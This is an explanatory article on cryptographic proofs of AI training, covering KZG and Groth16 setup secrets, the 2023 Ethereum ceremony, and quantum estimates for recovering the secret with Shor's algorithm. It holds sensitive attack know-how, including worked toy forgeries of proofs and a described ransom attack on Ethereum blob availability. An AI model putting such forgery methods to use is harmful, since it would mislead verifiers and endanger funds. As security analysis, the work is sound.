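# Forging proofs about AI training with a setup secret recovered by a quantum computer

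## What a proof about AI training asserts and why a verifier believes it

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a set of AI model weights came from running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. The developer can keep the data and weights secret, and the verifier, usually a program, can check the proof without repeating the training. Many of these proof systems depend on public parameters computed from a secret number. Anyone who learns that number can make the verifier accept false claims. A large enough quantum computer could recover the number from the public parameters with Shor's algorithm, and anyone who had it could then forge proofs on an ordinary laptop.

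The cryptocurrencies Ethereum, Zcash and Monero each use some version of the same mathematics to protect money. Their engineers have published much more than AI developers have about how the parameters are created and what happens when a proof system fails.

### The claim

A developer trains a model and publishes three commitments, one each to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data. The developer can later give an opening, which reveals the data, or a fact about it, in a form that anyone can check against the commitment. A commitment is binding if nobody can open it in two different ways. The developer also publishes a proof that the stated procedure, run on the committed data from the committed starting weights, produces the committed final weights.

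*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) defines such a relation for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model from many decision trees. The public part consists of commitments to the model and the dataset. The private part, which cryptographers call the witness, holds the model, the data and the random numbers used in the commitments. The statement is true if the public training algorithm outputs that model when run on that data. For neural networks, *zkDL* (2023) has the prover commit to the training data, the labels and the initial weights together.

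Melissaris and colleagues point out that without such evidence, a provider could supply a hand-made model, mix in unauthorised data or skip part of the training, and clients could not tell. The commitments can also be used in later audits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes audits in which the provider privately computes a function of the dataset, releases only the answer, and proves that the answer is correct.

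The claim only links three committed objects, so a dataset full of planted backdoors passes as easily as a clean one unless the developer also proves something about the data. Some systems with "proof of training" in their name make a different claim. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to finished weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves what score the weights get on them. The proof doesn't cover the training run, because proving every step for a large language model takes too much computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise rates training as substantially harder to prove than a single use of a model, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and much of it is random.

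Cryptographers want such a system to have three properties. Completeness means that an honest developer with a true claim can always convince the verifier. Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Soundness means that no prover can feasibly get a false statement accepted. Fuchsbauer explains in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* that these short proofs are strictly speaking "arguments", because their soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Soundness therefore depends on the assumption that certain computations are infeasible, and a quantum computer makes some of them feasible.

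### From a training step to polynomials

Proof systems of this family do their arithmetic in a finite field. For a prime p, the field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and after every sum or product you keep only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 101, 60 + 60 is 19, and −4 equals 97. Division works too. For example, 1/38 is 8 because 38 × 8 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1.

Ordinary training uses floating-point decimals, which fit badly into the field's arithmetic. Melissaris and colleagues add that floating-point results vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so there is no single correct run to check against. They recast XGBoost in fixed-point arithmetic, where whole numbers stand for scaled decimals, and lose at most 1% in accuracy. Numbers that are too large for the field wrap around, so an error of 110 becomes 9 in the toy field. A dishonest prover could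 cause such an overflow on purpose to make a bad model look properly trained, so the proof has to include checks that the numbers stay within range.

Now shrink the running example until it fits on a page. The model has one weight w and predicts w·x. The dataset is a single example, x = 2 with correct answer y = 10. The starting weight is 3, so the prediction p is 6, which is 4 too low. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/4 moves the weight to w′ = 5. Two equations capture the step:

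w · x = p, which is 3 × 2 = 6

x · (p − y) = 4(w − w′), which is 2 × (−4) = 4 × (3 − 5)

Both have the shape left × right = output. A circuit is a computation written out gate by gate, and *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) shows how any circuit of additions and multiplications breaks down into equations like these. A real training run would need an enormous number of them. *SoK* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 40 proof systems and finds the same general recipe behind them, which is to compile a program into a circuit and hand the circuit to a proving system.

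The equations then become polynomials. Let L(X) be the polynomial that takes the left-hand values, 3 at X = 1 and 2 at X = 2. That is L = 4 − X. The right-hand values 2 and −4 give R = 8 − 6X, and the outputs 6 and −8 give O = 20 − 14X. Both equations hold exactly when L·R − O is zero at X = 1 and at X = 2, in other words when it is a multiple of Z = (X − 1)(X − 2). And it is:

(4 − X)(8 − 6X) − (20 − 14X) = 6(X − 1)(X − 2)

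The quotient, H, is 6. Suppose the developer instead falsely claims a final weight of 50. The second output becomes 4 × (3 − 50), which is 14 in the field, and O becomes 8X − 2. L·R − O is then no longer a multiple of Z, so no polynomial quotient exists.

The verifier compares the two sides at one random point, because comparing every coefficient would take far too long for a real training run. This works because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points (Petkus, 2019, *Why and How zk-SNARK Works*). In the toy field, the false claim passes at no more than 2 of the 101 points, whatever constant H the developer fixes in advance. If the field has 10^77 elements and the polynomials have degree a trillion, the chance that a false claim passes is about 1 in 10^65.

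All of this assumes the developer fixed the polynomials before learning the point. Say the point is 17, where Z is 16 × 15 = 240, or 38 in the field. The verifier tests whether L·R equals O + 38·H at 17.

| Claimed final weight | H | L·R at 17 | O + 38·H at 17 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (true) | 6 | 88 × 7 = 10 | 85 + 38 × 6 = 10 | accepted |
| 50 (false) | 6 | 88 × 7 = 10 | 33 + 38 × 6 = 59 | rejected |
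| 50 (false) | 18 | 88 × 7 = 10 | 33 + 38 × 18 = 10 | accepted |

The last row is a forgery. A developer who knows that the test will happen at 17 needs 38·H to equal 10 − 33, which is 78, and one division gives H = 78/38 = 78 × 8 = 18. The two sides still disagree at almost every other point, but the verifier checks only 17.

### Hiding the test point on a curve

The developer therefore needs a way to fix polynomials without sending them. The simplest commitment is a hash of the data, a fingerprint that a public function computes. But to open it, the developer must send all the data, even though the verifier needs only the value at one point. Commitments built on elliptic curves let the developer prove that value without sending the whole polynomial.

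An elliptic-curve group is a collection of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Start from a fixed point G and keep adding it to get 2G, 3G and so on. In a toy group of 101 elements the multiples return to the start after 101 steps, so the multipliers follow the arithmetic above. Going from x to xG is quick even for an enormous x, because one can double repeatedly. Going back, from the points P and Q = xP to the number x, means computing a discrete logarithm. In the toy group anyone can do that by counting. The groups in real use have around 10^76 elements, and no known method on ordinary computers finishes in any realistic time. Shor's algorithm would. (Much of the literature writes xG as g^x, which is why x goes by the name "exponent".)

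Points let people calculate with numbers they cannot see. From aG and bG anyone can form (a + b)G, and from aG anyone can form 5aG. Nobody can multiply two hidden numbers this way, but a pairing allows one such multiplication. It takes aG from one curve group and bG′ from a second, and returns an element of a third group that depends only on the product ab. The verifier can therefore check a multiplication of hidden numbers without learning them. Because the result is in the third group, as Petkus notes, it cannot go into another pairing.

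To create a structured reference string, or SRS, someone picks a secret exponent τ, publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on up to the highest power needed, along with matching points in the second group, and destroys τ. The published file contains only the points, not τ. If τ = 17, the toy SRS is G, 17G, 87G, since 17² = 289, which is 87 modulo 101. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg showed how to commit to a polynomial with such a list in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, and the method is now called KZG after their initials. To commit to L(X) = 4 − X, the developer computes 4G − τG from the published points. The result is L(τ)G, here 88G, and it is a single point however long the polynomial is.

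With pairings, the verifier can test whether L·R = O + H·Z holds at X = τ. This is the same test as in the table, except that the point, which was 17 there, is hidden. The point was fixed before the developer wrote any polynomials, so the test is safe only because the developer does not know the point. Fuchsbauer writes that soundness "completely breaks down" if anyone knows τ, and that there is no known way to create even P, τP and τ²P without knowing it. In a setup ceremony, many people contribute to τ, and nobody knows it if at least one of them deletes their share. This protects against untrustworthy participants, but the public file still contains G and τG, which together determine τ.

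Unlike the toy test, complete systems also check that L, R and O come from one consistent set of values, and that those values match the published commitments to the data and weights. In many KZG-based systems, the test point is public. It comes from hashing the developer's earlier messages, so the developer cannot predict it when committing. In those systems, keeping τ secret protects the binding property. At X = 17 the polynomial 4 − X and the constant 88 have the same value, so they have the same commitment, 88G. A forger who knows τ can commit first, see the test point, and then choose which of the two to present as the committed polynomial.

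### The simulator

Cryptographers also use the secret exponent to show that proofs leak nothing, a property called zero-knowledge. They construct a simulator, an algorithm that uses the exponent to make accepted proofs without the witness. If the simulator's proofs look exactly like real ones, then a real proof contains no information about the training data or the weights, since someone who had never seen them could have produced the same thing.

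A simulator needs some advantage over real provers, or anyone could run it and the system would not be sound. In an SRS system, that advantage is the secret behind the parameters, called the trapdoor. Groth's simulator takes the relation, the trapdoor and the statement as inputs. In his own system, known as Groth16, a proof has three elements, and the simulator picks two at random and solves the verifier's equation for the third. The forger in the table solved for H in much the same way. Groth16's trapdoor consists of five secret numbers, including the secret exponent τ. Fuchsbauer found that τ alone is not enough to simulate Groth16 proofs, but that τ and one further value are. For the earlier systems he studied, τ was enough.

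The formal definition only requires the simulator to handle true statements. But no step in Groth's recipe depends on whether the statement is true, and Fuchsbauer concludes that anyone who knows the trapdoor can simulate proofs of false ones. Inspecting such a proof would not reveal the forgery, because its elements follow the same distribution as those of an honest proof. Under Groth's definition, even an observer who holds the trapdoor cannot tell a simulated proof from a real one.

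Designers cannot patch this away, because it follows from the design. In *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (2018), Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues call the simulator hypothetical and warn that a real party with the trapdoor could subvert the system. Fuchsbauer cites a result from earlier work with Bellare and Scafuro that, for any statement a verifier could not settle alone, a system with a reference string cannot be both zero-knowledge in the standard sense and sound against whoever chose the string.

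According to *Quantum Disruption* (Mallick, Zeldin and colleagues, 2025), Shor's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, breaks the soundness of Groth16 and of proofs built on KZG, but often leaves their zero-knowledge property intact. The developer's training data could well stay private after such an attack, but outsiders would no longer have a reason to believe anything the developer proved about it.

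Hash-based proofs, such as STARKs, contain no curve points and no τ, so computing discrete logarithms does not help a forger. Their soundness and zero-knowledge both depend on hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and the proofs are larger as a result.

### Two meanings of "universal"

"Universal" has two meanings in this literature. A universal SRS serves many circuits. *Snarky Ceremonies* describes it as working for all relations up to some size bound, and *Sonic* (2019) contrasts it with parameters specific to an individual relation. A developer with a universal SRS can change the training procedure and keep the same parameters. Universal forgery is an attacker's ability to produce an accepted proof of any statement that anyone can put to the verifier.

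Whether an SRS is universal does not determine whether someone holding its trapdoor can forge a proof of any statement. The original Groth16 needs a fresh SRS for each circuit, so its parameters are not universal, yet whoever holds the trapdoor for one circuit can forge a proof of any statement about that circuit, with any dataset and any final weights. With a universal SRS, a single recovered τ affects every circuit whose verifier relies on those parameters. How much a forger could then get accepted depends on what else each verifier checks.

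## The Ethereum ceremony: what honest participants protect

Ethereum is the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value, and people also run programs on it. To carry more traffic, it relies on rollups for much of the work. Rollups are separate networks that process transactions in bulk and post the data back to Ethereum in 128 KiB "blobs". Each blob has a KZG commitment, which requires an SRS. In 2023 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that coordinates much of Ethereum's development, ran a public setup ceremony to create this SRS.

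According to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), the ceremony ran for 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023, and collected 141,416 contributions, more than any earlier setup of its kind. Anyone with a GitHub account or a sufficiently active Ethereum address could join. Fewer people took part than there were contributions, because many contributions came from linked addresses with the same owner.

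The ceremony produced four SRSs on BLS12-381, an elliptic curve that supports pairings. Ethereum's specification gives each its own secret exponent. The SRSs contain 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 points in the first curve group, and each has 65 points in the second. The smallest is the right size for a blob, which holds 4,096 numbers of 32 bytes each.

### One update at a time

The ceremony begins with a file in which every point is G. This is a valid SRS for τ = 1, so at this stage everybody knows the secret. A participant then picks a secret share s and multiplies each point τ^k·G by s^k, which gives (sτ)^k·G. The participant can do this without knowing τ. The organisers published each output and passed it to the next contributor (Ethereum Foundation, 2023).

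Here is a ceremony with three participants in the toy group of 101 elements:

| After | Share | τG | τ²G | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | G | G | 1 |
| Alice | 3 | 3G | 9G | 3 |
| Bob | 5 | 15G | 23G | 15 |
| Carol | 88 | 7G | 49G | 7 |

Carol receives the points 15G and 23G. She multiplies the first by 88 and gets 7G, since 88 × 15 = 1,320 = 13 × 101 + 7. She multiplies the second by 88², which is 68 in the field, and gets 49G. The final secret exponent is 3 × 5 × 88 = 7 in the field, and 49G is the correct second point because 7² = 49.

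Carol also has to show that she built on Bob's file. She publishes 88G′, where G′ is the starting point of the second group, so that anyone can use pairings to compare two products. Pairing Bob's 15G with 88G′ gives 15 × 88 = 7, and pairing Carol's 7G with G′ gives 7 × 1 = 7. SECBIT Labs' *KZG10 Ceremony Audit Report* (2022) treats a message like 88G′ as a proof that the participant knows her share. Another pairing check, 49 × 1 = 7 × 7, confirms that the points encode powers of one number. In *How do trusted setups work?* (2022), Ethereum co-founder Buterin shows how to combine thousands of such checks into one by adding the points with random coefficients.

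The check on 88G′ stops the last participant from discarding everyone else's contributions. Suppose Carol ignores Bob's file and submits a fresh one with τ = 20, which only she knows. Her points G, 20G and 97G pass the test for consecutive powers, since 20² is 97 in the field. But she must also publish a point sG′ for which 15 × s = 20. The answer is s = 35, but finding it requires Bob's 15, which she has seen only as 15G. In a group of realistic size, she can't recover 15 from 15G.

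A participant could also sabotage the ceremony by contributing a share of zero, which would turn every later power into 0G and keep τ at zero whatever the remaining participants did. The coordinating server checked for this, but Sigma Prime's *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023) found that the check could be bypassed because the server accepted a malformed string of zero bytes and read it as 0G. Of its 15 findings, Sigma Prime rated only this one critical, and the developers fixed it. SECBIT Labs had examined the specification and the underlying cryptographic code the year before and found nothing critical.

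### What one honest participant guarantees

After the update, Carol's software clears her share from memory. Suppose Alice and Bob keep theirs and pool them. They know that τ is 15 times Carol's share, but her share could be any number from 1 to 100, and each gives a different τ, so they learn nothing about τ from their own shares. They could try to compute Carol's share from the published points, but they would have to solve a discrete logarithm.

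To learn τ on ordinary computers, conspirators need every share. If one dishonest group made 141,415 of the contributions, the one remaining honest contribution would still protect the result. In *SoK: Trusted setups for powers-of-tau strings*, Wang, Cohney and Bonneau survey more than 40 ceremonies and describe how organisers make it credible that at least one share has been destroyed. Organisers recruit people who have no reason to collude, and sometimes people who openly distrust the project. Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants, who physically destroyed their laptops afterwards.

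Participants generally cannot prove that their shares are gone, because digital data is easy to copy. The guarantee holds even if all but one of them keep their shares. Malware and faulty software are more worrying, since a single flaw could leak the shares of thousands of honest people. The Ethereum Foundation therefore encouraged contributors to run independently written programs in several languages. It also set aside two weeks for 14 special contributions with unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a self-driving car and a chemical explosion. Some of these contributors used machines disconnected from any network.

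All of these precautions keep people from having a copy of τ. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau define the secrecy of an SRS only against attackers limited to probabilistic polynomial time, roughly what ordinary computers can feasibly do, so their definition does not cover an attacker who runs Shor's algorithm.

### Deleted, but still computable

Alice and Bob's shares left 100 possible values for τ, but the published points leave only one. Each multiplier from 0 to 100 gives a different point, so exactly one turns G into 7G. The published points also determine τ uniquely on BLS12-381, where nobody can find it by trying each multiplier in turn. Although the participants destroyed every copy of τ, it can still be computed from two points they published.

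More participants wouldn't stop a quantum attacker, because a single discrete logarithm, computed from G and τG, gives τ, the product of all 141,416 shares. The number of participants doesn't affect the size of that calculation. Better deletion wouldn't help either. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau mention theoretical schemes that use quantum effects to prove that someone has erased a secret, but even if every participant supplied such a proof, the published points would still determine τ.

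An honest participant can't protect the ceremony's secret from a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, explains that a quantum computer can compute the secret from the public parameters, as the discrete logarithm between two points in the SRS. The paper calls this an on-setup attack, in which one quantum computation on fixed public parameters yields a secret that ordinary computers can use from then on. Ethereum's website is therefore wrong to claim, in *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, that one honest participant keeps the setup secure "even against quantum computers attempting to reverse-engineer it after the fact". The same page lists KZG among the things a quantum computer could break.

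Ceremonies are still worth holding. A person who generated an SRS alone and kept τ could forge proofs today on a laptop, and one honest participant in a ceremony prevents this. No existing quantum computer can recover τ. Once one can, its owner and anyone the owner shares τ with will be able to forge proofs despite the ceremony.

### Repeating the ceremony, or holding one for every proof

If Ethereum held a new ceremony once such a machine existed, the new file would again contain G and a new τG, and the attacker would run the same computation again. Google's researchers estimate that a run would take minutes for a comparable curve on fast hardware, while the 2023 ceremony took 208 days. Babbush and colleagues point out that, for signature keys, a machine can do the first half of the algorithm in advance because that half uses only parameters common to all targets. An attacker should be able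 to do the same for a new ceremony that keeps the standard starting point G.

A new ceremony would still prevent forgery by anyone who had bought the old τ and had no quantum computer, at least until they bought the new τ. Users would have to organise the ceremony, update every program that checks proofs, and stop trusting commitments made under the old parameters unless they could show that the commitments predated the attack.

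A more radical version is to make a fresh SRS for every proof, so that an attacker would need a new quantum computation to recover τ for each forgery. The verifier could then, in principle, accept only proofs that arrive before any known machine could have finished that computation. This would work best against slow quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues expect machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms to run two to three orders of magnitude slower than superconducting ones, so a computation that takes minutes on a superconducting machine would take days on one of these.

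The deadline is a problem for proofs of training because the developer needs the SRS before making any commitments with it, and proving a long computation takes a long time. A deadline long enough for an honest developer also gives a dishonest one hours or days to find τ. Someone who reads the proof a year later also needs a trustworthy record of when it arrived, because τ may be known by then and a forger could backdate a proof.

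The ceremonies would also be slow, since participants must take turns. In the survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, a contribution to the Ethereum ceremony took about 3 minutes and involved 7.21 MB of data. Proofs of large computations need far longer lists of points. For the ceremony of Aztec, a privacy project on Ethereum, the survey lists 5.71 GB and 3.3 hours per participant. Its 176 contributions would take 24 days back to back. A verifier who wants to convince only itself could skip the ceremonies and generate each SRS alone, but outsiders would have no reason to believe the resulting proofs. A developer with a quantum computer could also still recover τ from the points.

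### Keeping part of the SRS private

The organisers could not protect τ by withholding only τG or only G. Without τG, Shor's algorithm can still recover τ² from G and τ²G. In the toy ceremony, τ²G is 49G, so τ² is 49, whose square roots in the field are 7 and 94. The next point, τ³G, shows which root is τ, because it is 40G if τ is 7 and 61G if τ is 94. Without G, the algorithm can recover τ from any two neighbouring points, because each point is τ times the one before it, as 49G is 7 times 7G.

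Designers could also publish the points in a different form. Buterin describes an "evaluation form" of the SRS, for people who know a polynomial's values at certain inputs but not its coefficients. For polynomials like those in the toy training proof, which have values at X = 1 and X = 2, the two published points would be (2 − τ)G and (τ − 1)G. With τ = 7, these are 96G and 6G. Their sum is G, and the first plus twice the second is 108G, which equals 7G.

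The obstacle is general because anyone who can commit to the constant polynomial 1 and the polynomial X obtains G and τG, which are all that Shor's algorithm needs. This applies even if the points sit on a locked server that returns only finished commitments, as long as the commitments have the plain form described here, because the attacker can request those two commitments.

The organisers could keep the points from an attacker only by preventing the attacker from making commitments. That might suit a closed system in which every prover is trusted. But a developer proving something about its own training run must be able to commit, even though the verifier doesn't trust it. On Ethereum, anyone may post a blob. The points a verifier needs to check an opening, G′ and τG′, also determine τ.

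### What a recovered secret would do to Ethereum

Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, must check that each blob's data is available, because rollups need it to reconstruct their accounts. Downloading all the data would be slow, so in data availability sampling, each validator downloads a few random pieces, called cells, along with KZG proofs that the cells match the blob's commitment. If enough cells arrive and their proofs pass, the whole blob is very probably recoverable.

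According to Babbush and colleagues, an attacker who knew τ could forge the proofs for individual cells. Validators would then accept a blob as available even though nobody could rebuild it from the cells they had checked. Rollups that depended on the blob would stall, and the attacker could demand a ransom to release the missing data. The attacker could repeat this with later blobs without any further quantum computation.

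Babbush and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 million ETH was exposed to this risk as of February 2026. This is the total value tied to twelve large rollups and bridges, so it indicates how much money could get stuck but is a poor guide to how much an attacker could steal. Many rollups still have administrators who can pause them in an emergency, which would limit the damage.

The attacker could also sell the secret, which Babbush and colleagues describe as a potentially tradable exploit that works until Ethereum adopts a new setup. The secret is a number that fits in 32 bytes, and a buyer can test it on a laptop by multiplying G by it and comparing the result with the published τG. The seller can keep a copy and sell it again. A defender trying to identify who can forge proofs would therefore have to look well beyond the few organisations that own quantum computers.

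Ethereum's developers plan to replace KZG altogether. The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) reports a target of December 2029 for full protection against quantum attacks. The Ethereum Foundation's roadmap places quantum-safe blobs at a late milestone, after new validator signatures. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that the foundation's researchers settled on a single hash function for the upgrade in November 2026. Babbush and colleagues expect hash-based commitments to require more bandwidth and storage from validators than KZG does.

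## Google's 2026 estimate: computing the secret exponent with Shor's algorithm

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google Quantum AI, with co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, published an estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could compute a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Earlier work had put the number of qubits nearly 20 times higher. The researchers were mainly concerned with the signature keys that protect cryptocurrency accounts, but finding the secret exponent of an SRS is the same problem. The attacker knows two points, G and Q = τG, and has to compute τ.

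### From two points to τ

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A register of qubits can be in a superposition of many numbers at once. Each number has an amplitude, which you can picture as an arrow. Measuring the register gives one of the numbers at random, and numbers with longer arrows are more likely. In Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, the arrows of the useless answers cancel out before the measurement.

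Take the toy ceremony, where G and Q = 7G are public and the attacker doesn't know the 7. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Prepare two registers in an equal superposition of all pairs (a, b), with a and b running from 0 to 100. There are 10,201 pairs.
2. Compute the point aG + bQ in a third register.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the first two registers.
4. Measure them, which gives a pair (c, d).

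Because Q = 7G, the point in step 2 is (a + 7b)G, and 101 different pairs lead to each point. For example, (30, 0), (23, 1), (16, 2), (9, 3), (2, 4) and (96, 5) all lead to 30G. From one pair to the next, b rises by 1 and a falls by 7, modulo 101, so the secret is the amount by which a falls. Measuring at this stage would give one random pair, which reveals nothing about the secret.

The Fourier transform reveals the spacing. To find the arrow for a result (c, d), it turns the arrow of each pair (a, b) by (ac + bd)/101 of a full circle and adds up the turned arrows. The angle changes by (d − 7c)/101 of a circle between neighbouring pairs. If d = 7c modulo 101, the angle doesn't change, so all 101 arrows point the same way and add up. For any other d, they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. In symbols, the sum of e^(2πi·b(d − 7c)/101) over all b from 0 to 100 is 101 when d = 7c modulo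 101, and 0 otherwise.

Every measured pair (c, d) therefore satisfies d = τc modulo 101. If the result is (20, 39), then τ = 39/20. Modulo 101, 1/20 is 96, because 20 × 96 = 1,920 = 19 × 101 + 1. So τ is 39 × 96 = 3,744, which reduces to 7. The only useless result is (0, 0), which occurs on average once in 101 runs.

In a real circuit, the number of values each register can hold is a power of two, which doesn't match the size of the group, so the cancellation is slightly imperfect and a run can fail. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives a more than one-half chance that a single measurement is enough. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of a success rate of at least 2/3 for P-256, a common 256-bit curve. A failed run only delays the attacker, because one multiplication on an ordinary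 computer shows whether a candidate is τ.

One logarithm is enough however many powers of τ the organisers published, though recovering the separate exponents of Ethereum's four SRSs would take four.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. An ordinary computer first prepares tables of multiples of G and Q. The quantum circuit then reads a and b 16 bits at a time, looks up the matching multiple, and adds it to a running total. Because a and b are 256 bits each, this would take 32 additions. A plain table lookup replaces the first, and extra classical work replaces the last three, which leaves 28 point additions. Each one involves division modulo a 256-bit prime, which takes many operations because a quantum circuit cannot simply erase its intermediate results and has to undo the steps that produced them.

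### What ordinary computers can do

The generic classical attack computes points of the form aG + bQ until two of them coincide, which gives an equation for τ. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit on this approach. After W operations the attacker has about W²/2 pairs of points to compare, and each pair can coincide for at most one value of τ, so W must be near the square root of the group's size, or around 2^128 operations for a 256-bit curve. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names Pollard's rho method, which takes about that many operations, as one of the best generic attacks.

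The other points in an SRS help a classical attacker a little, as the cryptographer Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006. Suppose the toy SRS also includes τ^10·G. The nonzero numbers modulo 101 have only 10 distinct tenth powers, and each of these has 10 tenth roots. The attacker can first find which tenth power is τ^10 (it is 65) and then which of its 10 roots is τ. This takes two searches of 10 candidates each, instead of one search of 100. In general, if the SRS includes τ^d·G and d divides p − 1, where p is the size of the group, the attack takes about √(p/d) + √d operations instead of about √p.

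Ethereum's longest list has 32,768 points, so Cheon's attack speeds up the search for its τ by a factor of at most about 180, from roughly 2^127 operations to 2^120. A computer that did a billion billion of these operations per second would still take about 40 billion years. An SRS with 2^28 points would speed up the search by a factor of about 16,000, which is still too little to make it practical.

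Curves with pairings are also weaker against classical computers, because the pairing converts the problem into one in a finite field, where faster algorithms exist. Because of these algorithms, cryptographers have lowered their security estimates for BN254, the curve that most Groth16 verifiers on Ethereum use, from 2^128 to around 2^100 operations. That leaves an uncomfortable security margin for a long-lived system, but 2^100 operations is still beyond any existing computer.

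These figures cover only published attacks. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They were testing unreleased AI models when they found the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms, so nobody can tell from the statement whether discrete logarithms on BN254, BLS12-381 or any other curve have become easier to compute.

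### The March 2026 figures

Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, so engineers spread each dependable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical ones. Besides qubits, the main resource the algorithm needs is Toffoli gates, each of which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Error-corrected machines perform this operation slowly, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the algorithm takes.

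Babbush and colleagues give two versions of their circuit for secp256k1, the curve used for Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The lowest earlier gate count for a single logarithm was about 200 million, from a 2023 circuit by Daniel Litinski that needed more than twice as many logical qubits.

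To get from there to half a million physical qubits, they assume a flat superconducting chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and one operation in 1,000 fails. They correct errors with the surface code, the best-understood method for such chips. These assumptions match a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated. Designs with longer-range connections could bring the number closer to 100,000, but nobody has yet shown those connections working in superconducting hardware.

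The running time estimate also assumes that the control electronics take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. Adding 50% for overhead gives 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. The widely quoted figure of nine minutes applies to a machine that has already done the first half of the computation and is waiting for a target. This preparation helps an attacker who must finish before a bitcoin payment is confirmed, but someone computing τ from parameters that have been public for years has little need for it.

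### Other curves

The detailed estimates are for secp256k1, which doesn't support pairings, so KZG and Groth16 can't use it. Babbush and colleagues give expectations for the curves that proof systems do use, but no rigorous count.

| Curve | Where it appears | Coordinate size | Expected cost of one logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures | 256 bits | 18 to 23 minutes on the machine above |
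| Pasta curves | Zcash's Halo 2 proofs | 255 bits | Same order of magnitude |
| BN254 | Groth16 proofs checked on Ethereum | 254 bits | Only moderately higher |
| BLS12-381 | Ethereum's blobs, older Zcash proofs | 381 bits | A somewhat larger machine |

Schrottenloher's circuits give firmer support for the BN254 row. secp256k1 uses a prime very close to a power of two, so division with remainder takes fewer gates. The primes used by pairing curves lack this shortcut, so he also counted the gates for an arbitrary 256-bit prime. The number of qubits stays the same, but his more compact circuit goes from about 72 million to 106 million Toffoli gates. BN254's coordinates are slightly shorter than 256 bits, so it should also need about 106 million.

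BLS12-381 has longer coordinates than a 256-bit curve, but its group has only about 2^255 elements, so the exponents don't get longer and 28 additions are still enough. Each addition needs more than twice as many gates, because the gate count grows roughly with the square of the coordinate length. Scaling up Schrottenloher's compact circuit gives about 1,750 logical qubits and 230 million Toffoli gates, which would take around an hour at the speed Google assumes. This projection is rough because nobody has published a complete circuit for this curve. It agrees with Babbush and colleagues, who expect some registers to grow by half but still think the first machines able to break 256-bit curves will also be able to break BLS12-381.

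### Estimates since March

Google kept its circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but within months other people had published designs that were as good or better. Schrottenloher's design, published in June, uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, helped run an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to shrink the circuit for a single point addition. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contestants cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates by 86%. The contest task was slightly easier than the one in Shor's algorithm, but a version of the contest circuit adapted to the real task still uses fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits.

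In July, Luo and colleagues reduced the number of logical qubits to 835 by packing the intermediate values of the division into shared space. This requires about 2 billion Toffoli gates, which would take around eight hours at 15 microseconds each. Using fewer logical qubits doesn't guarantee a smaller machine, because a longer computation needs stronger error correction and so more physical qubits per logical qubit.

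Guang and colleagues published the newest design in November. They compare it with a September design by Thomas Häner and colleagues, which needs 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates and has an estimated success probability of 0.861 per attempt, or 0.997 over three attempts. The November design splits the work into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. Each run yields only a few bits of information about the secret, and an ordinary computer combines them. The machine has to preserve its quantum state only until the current run ends, so shorter runs tolerate a higher error rate. Guang and colleagues directed AI coding agents, which did the search and built the circuits.

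Guang and colleagues prove that a run covering too few values of a and b gives almost no information, and that this kind of splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 within their budget. Their total saving is a factor of 3.87, and the rest of it comes from more efficient arithmetic.

| Design for a 256-bit curve | Date | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run | Runs |
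|---|---|---|---|---|
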